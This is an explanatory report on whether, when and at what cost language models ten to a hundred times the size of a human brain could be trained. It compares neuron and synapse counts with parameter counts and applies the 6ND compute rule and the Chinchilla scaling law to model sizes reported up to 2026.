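# Neural networks larger than the human brain, trained on web data: whether, when and at what cost

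## Neurons, synapses and parameters

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. It learns by adjusting the constants in that arithmetic until its outputs improve. The networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models, which take in text and compute what is likely to come next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) traces their growth from 100 million adjustable constants in 2018 to 175 billion two years later in GPT-3, the OpenAI network that the paper introduces. This growth raises the question of whether, when and at what cost anyone could train a network ten or a hundred times the size of a human brain on text from the web. The answer depends a great deal on what one counts when comparing the size of a network with that of a brain.

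A neuron is a nerve cell that gathers signals from other neurons and, when enough arrive close together, sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the connections through which one neuron makes another more or less likely to send a pulse. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and most neuroscientists think this is a large part of how animals learn.

The artificial counterpart of a neuron is a unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight of that connection, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function (a common one replaces any negative sum with zero). A weight corresponds roughly to a synapse, and weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The analogy is loose, and researchers disagree about how many parameters it takes to match one synapse.

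Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, a bank of ordinary units that works on one position at a time. Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward parts.

### How a network learns from web text

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. The network takes a sequence of tokens as input and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary in that study had 50,257 tokens. The training program then computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network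 gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. A network that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8 on every token.

The program then uses calculus, working backwards from the loss, to find whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. GPT-3 went through this cycle roughly 100,000 times, with up to 3.2 million tokens in each round and 300 billion in all. This is pretraining, the first and longest stage in making a language model.

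The web is so useful as training material because the text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label anything. This also means the loss contains no term for truth, so a network lowers its loss by predicting a wrong date wherever the text has one.

Developers can still choose what the network is trained on. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. They then added smaller collections that they considered better and sampled them more heavily. An epoch is one pass through a text, and GPT-3 was trained for 3.4 epochs on English Wikipedia, some 3 billion tokens, but only 0.44 epochs on the filtered Common Crawl text. Even so, Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training text and Wikipedia 3%.

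### Dense and mixture-of-experts networks

GPT-3 is a dense network, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts network uses only some of them. It replaces the single feed-forward bank in a layer with many banks, called experts, and a small router. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the one or few with the highest scores. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and engineers don't decide which expert handles which tokens.

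A mixture-of-experts network's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses on one token. If a layer has 128 experts and sends each token to two, it uses only one sixty-fourth of its expert parameters on that token, though the attention part still runs in full. The total determines how much memory the network needs, while the active count determines most of the arithmetic. Designers adopted this approach early because it lets a network store many parameters without using them all on every token. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, lists two Google networks of this type, GShard with 600 billion parameters and Switch with 1.5 trillion, from the same period as the dense GPT-3 with its 175 billion. A network's total parameter count can therefore overstate its computation per token by a factor of ten or more.

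### Counting the brain

The accepted figure for the human brain was 100 billion neurons for half a century, according to *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a history of cell counting. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel recalls in BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* that she searched the literature for the original count and found that nobody had done one.

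In her own method, the isotropic fractionator, the experimenter dissolves brain tissue in detergent, which frees the cell nuclei, and shakes the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread. A dye makes every nucleus glow under the microscope, and because the nuclei are evenly spread, the experimenter can calculate the total from counts in small samples. A second stain marks NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of almost all types of neuron, to show what share of the nuclei came from neurons. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which applies the method to eight carnivore species, reports that its results agree with those of careful counting on tissue slices and that it takes less time.

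The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of the brains of four men aged 50 to 71, which found an average of 86.1 billion with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated a 95% confidence interval for that average of 73 to 99 billion. He also found a second study, by Roberto Lent's group, that used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84. Their average was 67.3 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion, so the two intervals meet only at their edges. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against 1,291, but among the five women the heavier brains did not have more neurons, which makes weight a doubtful explanation for the difference. Goriely concluded that we do not know the number. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) responded to the criticism of sample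 size and stood by the figure, but advised caution in using it.

This disagreement hardly matters for a comparison with networks, because the range from 61 to 99 billion spans less than a factor of two, while the network sizes in question differ by factors of ten.

The location of the neurons matters more. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, reports that 16 billion of the 86 billion, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet that handles much of perception, language and planning. Most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head best known for helping to coordinate movement. According to *Scale of the Human Brain*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, granule cells have only a handful of synapses each, whereas a Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have up to 200,000. A raw neuron count is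 therefore mostly a count of the brain's least connected cells, which can greatly distort comparisons between species. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the African elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but that 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain.

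Synapses are harder to count than neurons because they have no nucleus to stain, and turning the brain into a soup would destroy them. Anatomists instead estimate the total from samples. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) describes the method for the neocortex, which is nearly all of the human cortex. Anatomists choose half of the brain at random, divide it into four regions and estimate the volume of each. They then stain the synapses, count them in small samples to get a density, and multiply density by volume. The usual figure of 1.5 × 10^14 synapses, or 150 trillion, in the neocortex comes from work of this kind. *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, takes the figure from Pakkenberg and colleagues' *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003).

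AI Impacts extends this to the whole brain and estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses. It starts from 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex, the product of 20 billion neurons and 7,000 connections each. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only about 44% of its energy. If synapses are proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex; if they are proportional to energy use, it has about 2.3 times as many. The estimate is a guess, and its weak point is that AI Impacts knew of no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex.

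Multiplying the number of neurons by 7,000 synapses per neuron probably doesn't count each synapse twice. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* quotes the article that gave the 7,000 figure, and the same passage gives a total of 1.5 × 10^14 synapses for the cortex, so the 7,000 looks like a total divided by a number of neurons. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, which estimates the storage a full map of human synapses would take, does halve the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, because every synapse joins two neurons.

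Looser estimates also circulate, most often 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. AI Impacts traced that range to a website that gave no citation or explanation. A popular value within it, 7 × 10^14, seems to come from a Wikipedia error that applied the neocortex's 7,000 connections per neuron to all 100 billion neurons in the brain. Another BioNumbers entry gives 3.6 × 10^14 for the cortex alone, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, with a note that the per-neuron figure does not appear in its cited source. The upper end of the range therefore has little support. The lower end, 10^14, is somewhat below the measured value for the neocortex and is a reasonable low estimate.

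A complete map of the human brain would settle the matter, but none is near. Scientific American describes a map of a fruit fly's brain as the first full map of an animal brain. It covers 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and took an international consortium years to make. A human brain with 10^14 synapses would have two million times as many connections.

### What "ten to a hundred times a brain" can mean

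If someone proposes a network with 10 to 100 times as many neurons as a brain, the least demanding interpretation counts each parameter as one neuron, which gives 0.86 to 8.6 trillion parameters. Switch passed the lower end of that range by early 2021, and the largest networks of 2026 are, by report or estimate, at or near the upper end. But this interpretation equates a single connection in the network with a whole cell that has thousands of connections, and few people who talk about building something larger than a brain can mean this.

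Taken literally, the proposal calls for one unit per neuron, or 0.86 to 8.6 trillion units. GPT-3 has only about 4.7 million feed-forward units (96 layers of 49,152), some 34 times the number of neurons in a fruit fly. Each unit has 12,288 incoming and 12,288 outgoing weights, or 24,576 in total. At that ratio, the proposed network would need about 2 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 parameters, or 50% more with attention weights included.

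The ratio depends on GPT-3's shape, though, so assuming one unit per neuron doesn't determine a network's size unless its shape is also specified. The number of weights per unit grows with the width of the layers. If an engineer kept 96 layers and widened them until they held 0.86 trillion units, the network would have roughly 4 × 10^21 parameters. To stay near 2 × 10^16, the engineer would have to keep GPT-3's width and add about 17 million banks of units, which is conceivable only in something like a mixture-of-experts design.

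Matching parameters to synapses avoids this. It compares connections with connections, so the shape of the network does not matter and the granule cells of the cerebellum count only for their few synapses. The low estimate for the brain is 10^14 synapses and the high one, from AI Impacts, is 3.2 × 10^14, so a network ten to a hundred times larger would have about 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 parameters. That is a thousand times the figure for one parameter per neuron, or somewhat more. It is also about a tenth of the figure for one unit per neuron at GPT-3's width, because a GPT-3 unit has some 25,000 weights and the average human neuron has only 2,000 to 4,000 synapses.

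The rest of this report measures a brain's size by its synapses, counting each as one parameter. A brain-sized network is one with at least 10^14 total parameters. The test cases are networks of 10^14, 10^15 and 10^16 parameters, equal to one, ten and a hundred brains on the low estimate. If AI Impacts' higher estimate is right, each equals fewer brains, and the largest equals only 31 to 56.

### The arithmetic of training

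The usual measure of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A short rule gives the total for a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens the network processes in training, including repeats.

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the network makes its prediction, it multiplies an input by the parameter and adds the product to a sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass traces the loss back through the layers. At each layer, it calculates how the loss changes with each parameter, which is used to adjust the parameters, and how the loss changes with each of the layer's inputs, which is needed for the same calculation in the layer before. Each of these two results takes about as many operations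 as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four more.

Brown and colleagues calculate 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP this way for GPT-3, which has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A machine performing 10^15 operations a second would need ten years to do this. Their table also shows why N must include only active parameters. In T5, an older Google network, one half processes the input and the other half produces the output, so each token passes through only half of the parameters. Brown and colleagues therefore count 3 FLOP per parameter per token for T5 instead of 6.

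The rule omits part of the computation in attention, the comparison of each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of text the network processes at once. Kaplan and colleagues consider the omission safe as long as the network's width is well above one twelfth of that length in tokens. GPT-3 processed 2,048 tokens at a time with a width of 12,288, and by their formula the missing term adds under 2%. At that width, the missing term would equal the computation the rule counts if the text were about 147,000 tokens long. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) likewise concludes that the simple form holds when the network is large, or when the text is short and the vocabulary small. The rule should therefore work best for very large networks, unless developers pretrain them on very long stretches of text.

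The table applies the rule to the three test sizes, first for a dense network and then for a mixture-of-experts network that uses an illustrative 1% of its parameters on each token.

| Total parameters | Brains, at 10^14 synapses | Brains, at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 | FLOP per training token, dense | FLOP per training token, 1% active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1 | 0.31 to 0.56 | 6 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^12 |
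| 10^15 | 10 | 3.1 to 5.6 | 6 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^13 |
| 10^16 | 100 | 31 to 56 | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^14 |

GPT-3 needed about 10^12 FLOP per token. The smallest dense network in the table would need nearly 600 times that, and its mixture-of-experts counterpart about six times, although both would have to store 100 trillion parameters. The total compute also depends on D, the number of tokens, and experts disagree much more about D than about the size of the brain.

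## The view that networks will grow to brain size

Most people who expect networks of 10^14 parameters or more argue from past trends. Engineers have built larger networks whenever better hardware let them, and the larger networks have mostly performed better. These people cite the brain as evidence that networks can grow further, since it has far more connections than the networks of any year so far.

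Dean and Ng (2012) made the argument for Google in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, when most networks in use had only 1 to 10 million connections. Their team spread a network with more than 1 billion connections over 16,000 processor cores and trained it on unlabelled still frames from YouTube videos. One of its units learned to respond strongly to pictures of cats, and the team reported a 70% relative improvement on the best earlier accuracy in a standard image classification test. Dean and Ng conceded that there is no accepted way to compare networks with brains, but as a very rough comparison they put an adult brain at around 100 trillion connections, which left "lots of room to grow".

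Growth was fastest between 2018 and 2021. *Dive into Big Model Training* (Liu and Jiang, 2022) lists OpenAI's first GPT at 110 million parameters in June 2018, GPT-2 at 1.5 billion in February 2019, GPT-3 at 175 billion in May 2020 and Google's Switch Transformer at 1.6 trillion in January 2021 (*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* gives 1.5 trillion). On the first paper's figures, parameter counts grew more than 14,000-fold in 31 months. Some of this growth came from software that splits one network over many chips. Megatron-LM, with 8.3 billion parameters in September 2019, ran on 512 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic in modern training.

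Liu and Jiang say developers kept enlarging networks because larger ones worked better. They cite Kaplan and colleagues, who found that the loss falls smoothly as parameters, text and compute increase, and they expect even larger networks to do better. They also point to GPT-3, which could take on a new task from a few examples in its input, whereas developers had usually retrained the whole network for each task. That ability surprised many people and encouraged hope that further growth would bring others. *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, a 2021 WIRED article, quotes Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, on whether a GPT a hundred times larger would necessarily be smarter. He thought it was hard to be sure but was "optimistic".

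Engineers who build recommender systems, the networks that choose which videos or advertisements to show people, had reached the same conclusion. Lian, Yuan and colleagues (2021), most of them at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and its US arm, wrote in *Persia* that every jump in model size had brought a significant gain in quality. They estimated that a 0.1% drop in accuracy would cost about a million dollars in revenue, and they believed that models with 100 trillion parameters would arrive soon.

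The argument from the brain is weaker than the argument from performance. If one synapse is worth one parameter, the brain shows that 100 trillion parameters can be enough for human abilities. But fewer might also be enough, and a network trained on text might not use its parameters in the same way.

### The sizes of 2025 and 2026

After Switch, published parameter counts stopped rising for several years. The largest networks that Liu and Jiang list for 2022 are Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion. Both are dense, and each has a third as many parameters as Switch.

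Trillion-parameter networks reappeared in 2025, this time as products. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a mixture-of-experts network with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026) reports that Alibaba followed with Qwen-3-Max-Preview in September 2025 and DeepSeek with V4 in late April 2026.

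Some of the figures for late 2026 can be checked much more fully than others, and Kimi K3's is the firmest. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot promises to release the full weights by 27 July, and anyone who downloads them can count the parameters. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that 50 billion parameters are active on each token. That is exactly 16/896 of the total, the share of experts that K3 uses on each token, so it leaves out the parts that run on every token, such as attention. The newsletter arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, which summarises Moonshot's later technical report, gives an active count of 104 billion.

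There is much less evidence for the figures above 3 trillion. The Financial Times, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was training a network with as many as 10 trillion parameters, according to an August Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026). Reuters could not verify the report, and ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters. The network was still in pretraining, which typically takes three to six months, so there was no product to examine yet.

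The same story gives "industry estimates" of about 8 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and about 5 trillion for its Fable 5. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses the sizes of its networks, and the story includes no method for the estimates, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Executives' statements warrant at least as much caution. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, told WIRED that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. Five years later, the highest reported or estimated parameter count for a language model is about a tenth of that.

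| Date | Network | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | Google's image network | over 1 billion | not given | developer |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | developer |
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | 1.6 trillion | not given | developer |
| 2021 | M6-10T | 10 trillion | not given | developer |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | developer |
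| 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | not given | developer, through the press |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | developer |
| 2026 | Fable 5 | about 5 trillion | not disclosed | industry estimate |
| 2026 | Mythos 5 | about 8 trillion | not disclosed | industry estimate |
| In training, August 2026 | ByteDance's unnamed network | up to 10 trillion | not disclosed | press report |

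This record supports the growth view less than it first appears to. Leaving aside M6-10T for now, the largest published total parameter count rose from 1.6 trillion in early 2021 to 2.8 trillion in 2026, less than doubling in over five years. If the ByteDance report is correct, the increase is still only sixfold. Kimi K3 also has fewer active parameters than GPT-3 had in 2020, so it does less arithmetic on each token.

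However, there is good reason to expect growth. Moonshot roughly tripled both total and active parameters between K2 and K3, in about a year. The American developers with the most computing power do not publish the size of their networks, so the largest ones may be missing from the published record.

### Ten trillion parameters in ten days

Alibaba trained M6-10T, the odd entry in the table, in 2021, and no developer has yet published a larger total parameter count for a language model that people can use. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021) explain in *M6-10T* how they trained it with 512 GPUs in about ten days.

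M6 is a transformer that works with both text and images. Nearly all of the 10-trillion-parameter version's size comes from the number of experts. Each expert has 1,024 inputs, 9,984 units and 1,024 outputs, so its two sets of weights contain about 20 million parameters. With 10,240 experts in each of 48 layers, the total is 10.05 trillion parameters. The layers are no wider than those of the 350-million-parameter network that Lin and colleagues used as a baseline, and a twelfth as wide as GPT-3's.

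Memory was the main obstacle. To fit the full network on 512 GPUs, the engineers had to keep many of its parameters in the host computers' ordinary memory and copy them back and forth at every step, which took up most of the time. In a trial with 78 billion parameters on 8 GPUs, a step took 89 seconds with all the parameters in host memory and 45 seconds with half the layers kept on the GPUs. With the full 10 trillion parameters, a step took about 180 seconds.

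Lin and colleagues got around this by training in two stages. During the shared stage, all 48 layers use a single set of weights. The input still passes through 48 layers of computation, but the machines store only one layer's parameters, about 209 billion. The training program adds up the corrections computed for each of the 48 layers and applies the sum to the shared set. All of this fits on 256 GPUs without using host memory, and each training step takes 14 seconds.

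The separate stage begins when the engineers copy the shared layer 48 times and let each copy change independently. Copying raises the parameter count from about 209 billion to 10 trillion, but it doesn't change what the network computes until further training makes the layers differ.

Each training step is slower once the layers are separated, but keeping them shared for too long limits how much the network can learn. Lin and colleagues suggest a test for when to separate them. At regular intervals, the engineers separate the layers and train for a short while, say half an hour, then return to the starting point and train for the same time with the layers still shared. They separate the layers for good once doing so makes the loss fall faster.

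The whole run took about 15,000 steps over ten days. Steps took 14 seconds with shared layers and 180 seconds with separate ones, which implies roughly 11,000 of the first kind and 4,000 of the second. The full set of 10 trillion parameters therefore trained for about 4,000 steps, compared with some 100,000 for GPT-3. Each GPU processed 8 samples per step. If a sample was 512 tokens long, as in the team's smaller experiments, the network trained on 20 to 30 billion tokens, or about one token for every 300 to 500 parameters, compared with nearly two tokens per parameter for GPT-3.

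Training M6-10T took ten days on 512 GPUs, or 14 GPU-years. Lin and colleagues put the training of GPT-3 at around 300 GPU-years. M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about a twentieth of the GPU time to train.

It is hard to tell whether its larger size made M6-10T any better. Its loss was lower than that of Alibaba's earlier 1-trillion-parameter network after the same number of samples, which fits the claim that larger networks predict better. But the paper reports only M6-10T's loss on Alibaba's own collection of text and images, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether the extra parameters would help with any actual task.

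Their tests with a smaller network are a reason for doubt. They trained a network with 1.4 billion parameters in three ways for the same length of time and compared the results by perplexity, a form of the loss in which lower is better. (A network that spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 20.) On a set of Wikipedia articles, the network scored 56.8 with shared layers throughout, 26.8 with separate layers throughout and 23.6 with the two-stage method, so the method clearly saves time. But the baseline, with only 350 million parameters, scored 16.6. The larger network needed longer training to reach 16.5 and still did slightly worse on a test of summarising, so having four times as many parameters brought almost no benefit.

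Some later accounts of the field leave out M6-10T. In the South China Morning Post, Chang counts Alibaba among the first to pass a trillion parameters, with its network of September 2025. Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, had trained M6-10T, a network ten times that size, four years earlier.

### Claims to have passed 100 trillion

In 2021, three groups announced systems as large as a brain or larger. The best documented, the Persia recommender, has 100 trillion parameters, almost all of which are entries in lookup tables.

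A recommender keeps a row of numbers for each user, video or advertisement. When a record contains an ID, the system fetches the matching row and passes it to an ordinary neural network, which predicts whether the user will click. Training adjusts only the fetched rows and the neural network. In the largest version of Persia, the tables held 100 trillion parameters and the neural network 12 million. Lian and colleagues note that a larger table adds almost no computation, because finding a row takes only slightly longer. By the 6ND rule, training the neural network on one record takes about 15,000 times less arithmetic than training GPT-3 on one token.

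For this test, Lian and colleagues started from 44 million records of advertising clicks and added random IDs until the tables reached the size they wanted. At 128 numbers to a row, 100 trillion parameters make about 780 billion rows, or nearly 18,000 for every record. Unless each record carried thousands of random IDs, a pass through the data can't have used most of the rows. The team found that the number of records the system processed per second held steady as the tables grew. They don't report accuracy for this version, which could learn little from the added rows because the IDs were random.

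Kuaishou had a real recommender with 2 trillion table parameters, trained on 3 billion records of its users' behaviour. It scored 72.6% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Lian and colleagues also say that Facebook had a recommender with 12 trillion parameters. Recommenders of that size were already larger than any published language model of 2026, but nobody considered them equivalent to a tenth of a brain.

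Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate, each cut from a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras (2021) announced "the world's first brain-scale AI solution", which would let a single machine support networks of more than 120 trillion parameters. In *Announcing the Cerebras Architecture for Extreme-Scale AI*, Lie (2021), then the company's chief hardware architect, compared this figure to the number of synapses in a human brain. The parameters would be stored in a separate memory box and sent to the chip as needed. *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the box's capacity at up to 2.4 petabytes (2.4 million gigabytes), or 20 bytes for each of 120 trillion parameters. That is enough to hold each parameter and the extra numbers that training stores for it.

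The 120 trillion figure was a claim about how many parameters the hardware could hold. Feldman told WIRED that Cerebras had built the system "with synthetic parameters" and said "we haven't trained a model", because no network of that size existed. Cerebras had not published any benchmark results at the time either.

BaGuaLu, a training system that Chinese researchers built for a Sunway supercomputer, has the largest number of parameters of all. Liu and Jiang list it at 174 trillion, a record that "even rivals the number of synapses in a human brain". The forecasting site Metaculus later settled a question based on this record. But the list gives only a name, a size and a date, and BaGuaLu is missing from Liu and Jiang's companion table, which shows how much text some well-known networks used and how long they took to train.

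Later events make it very unlikely that a useful network of 174 trillion parameters came out of the project. The Standard reports that two networks of 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 from the delivery company Meituan, led the Chinese industry until Kimi K3 appeared. If a working network a hundred times larger had existed since 2021, someone would surely have used it or at least compared it with these. The follow-up system from Tsinghua University is further evidence, since the largest test that Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) present in *BaGuaLu-2* is a network of 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs.

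### Storing parameters and training them

Before any of these announcements, engineers could already store larger networks than they could train. In 2020 the developers of ZeRO, a method for dividing a network's memory among many GPUs, calculated that 1,024 GPUs could hold more than a trillion parameters. According to Liu and Jiang, they then trained a network of 17 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power to train a larger one.

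Storage has become easier since then. One hundred trillion parameters take up 200 terabytes at two bytes each. For the Persia test, Lian and colleagues rented 30 cloud servers with 12 terabytes of memory each, or 360 terabytes in total. A company with a large budget could have stored a brain-sized network in 2021. If storage had been the main limit on growth, the language models of 2026 would be far larger than they are.

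Training takes much more data and compute. Kimi K2 has a tenth of M6-10T's parameters but was trained on more than 500 times as much text, by the estimate above. Its pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, nearly ten times GPT-3's total.

It also needs memory for activations, which parameter counts don't include. These are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which a GPU has to keep until the backward pass uses them. Engineers can spread the parameters over more GPUs, but Zhai and colleagues point out that this does little to reduce the memory each GPU needs for activations, because a larger cluster needs proportionally more text in each step to keep all its GPUs busy.

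Mixture-of-experts networks make memory problems worse because the router sometimes sends an unusually large share of tokens to a few experts, and the GPUs that hold those experts must store more activations. Zhai and colleagues found that the highest load was at most 1.2 times the average in 97.1% of training steps but reached 2.6 times the average in the worst step. If one GPU runs out of memory, the whole job stops. In a test with 512 GPUs, each restart took 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. Leaving memory free at all times avoided this risk but lowered the speed from 30.0% to 24.6% of the chips' theoretical maximum.

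BaGuaLu-2 adjusts its memory use from one batch to the next and reached 35% of peak speed on the full cluster, or just over 2 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, Kimi K2's pretraining would take about 17 days. The cluster had 24 times as many GPUs as Alibaba used for M6-10T, which has ten times as many parameters as Kimi K2.

Even a very large supercomputer doesn't remove the difficulty. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining networks on trillions of tokens with Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The largest network tried had 220 billion total parameters, about one eight-hundredth as many as BaGuaLu, and 10 billion active ones.

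Kimi K3 is still the largest network in public use with a total parameter count published by its developer. A brain-sized network would have about 36 times as many parameters.

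## The view that smaller networks trained on more text are better

A developer can accept that larger networks predict text better and still think a brain-sized one would be a bad use of money. Under the 6ND rule, a compute budget fixes only the product of active parameters and training tokens. Doubling the size of a dense network therefore halves the text it can be trained on with the same budget, and the extra parameters may help less than the lost text would have.

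In 2020 the best evidence favoured larger networks over more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the optimal network size grows as C^0.73 and the optimal amount of text as C^0.27, where C is the compute budget. This means a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a network 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Their formulas imply that a network of 10^14 parameters needs only about 3 trillion tokens, a fifth of what Kimi K2 used.

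Kaplan and colleagues did not expect their formulas to hold that far, though. They had a separate law for the lowest loss that a given amount of text allows. Because their recipe adds text so slowly, the loss it predicts eventually drops below that limit, which is impossible. The two curves cross near 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and the researchers expected their predictions to fail at or before that point.

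### The Chinchilla law

The advice changed two years later, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported on more than 400 networks that they had trained at DeepMind. The networks had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and the training texts ran from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A short formula describes the loss at the end of training:

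L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every word of a text. The second term is the extra loss from the network's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from the finite amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the results.

The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the results from the coloured dots in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although two other methods in the original paper gave about 20. The published error ranges were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors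 confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, which imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

To find the best size for a budget, one replaces D with C/6N, so that a larger N automatically means less text. As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third rises. Their sum is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

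At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as 1% more text. Solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

α and β are nearly equal, so a is close to one half (0.51 with the corrected constants). Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, each roughly tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this against Gopher, a DeepMind network with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This is almost exactly the optimum that the corrected formula gives for Gopher's budget, 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. The formula also shows that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size, since its text penalty was 0.13 and its size penalty only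 0.05. For Chinchilla both penalties are about 0.08, and their sum falls from 0.18 to 0.16.

That seemingly small gain came with much better test results. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 62 tasks in another collection. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had more than seven times as many parameters, on most of the tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues had scores.

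Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Engineers usually lower it during a run, on a schedule set in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so the losses they recorded partway through were higher than those of runs planned to end at that point. This distorted their comparison of short runs with long ones. Many of their networks were also very small, with under 100 million parameters. In a direct test at 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one network of 4.7 billion parameters, close to the size Kaplan's rule recommends, and one of 2.8 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller network finished with the lower loss.

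### A dense network the size of a brain

At 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule becomes C = 120 × N². Training a network ten times larger therefore takes ten times as much text and a hundred times as much compute.

| Parameters, all active | Tokens, at 20 per parameter | Training FLOP | Multiple of Kimi K2's pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^10 (Chinchilla) | 1.4 × 10^12 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.2 |
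| 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 40 |
| 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 4,000 |
| 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 400,000 |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 40 million |
| 10^16 | 2 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^34 | 4 billion |

The 10^14-parameter network would take about 19,000 years to train at the speed BaGuaLu-2 reached on its full cluster. Even the networks in the second and third rows looked very hard to train a few years ago. In *The AI Brick Wall*, Patel (2023) estimated that training would cost about $300 million for 1 trillion parameters and $30 billion for 10 trillion, and concluded that the practical limit for dense networks on the chips of the time was between those sizes.

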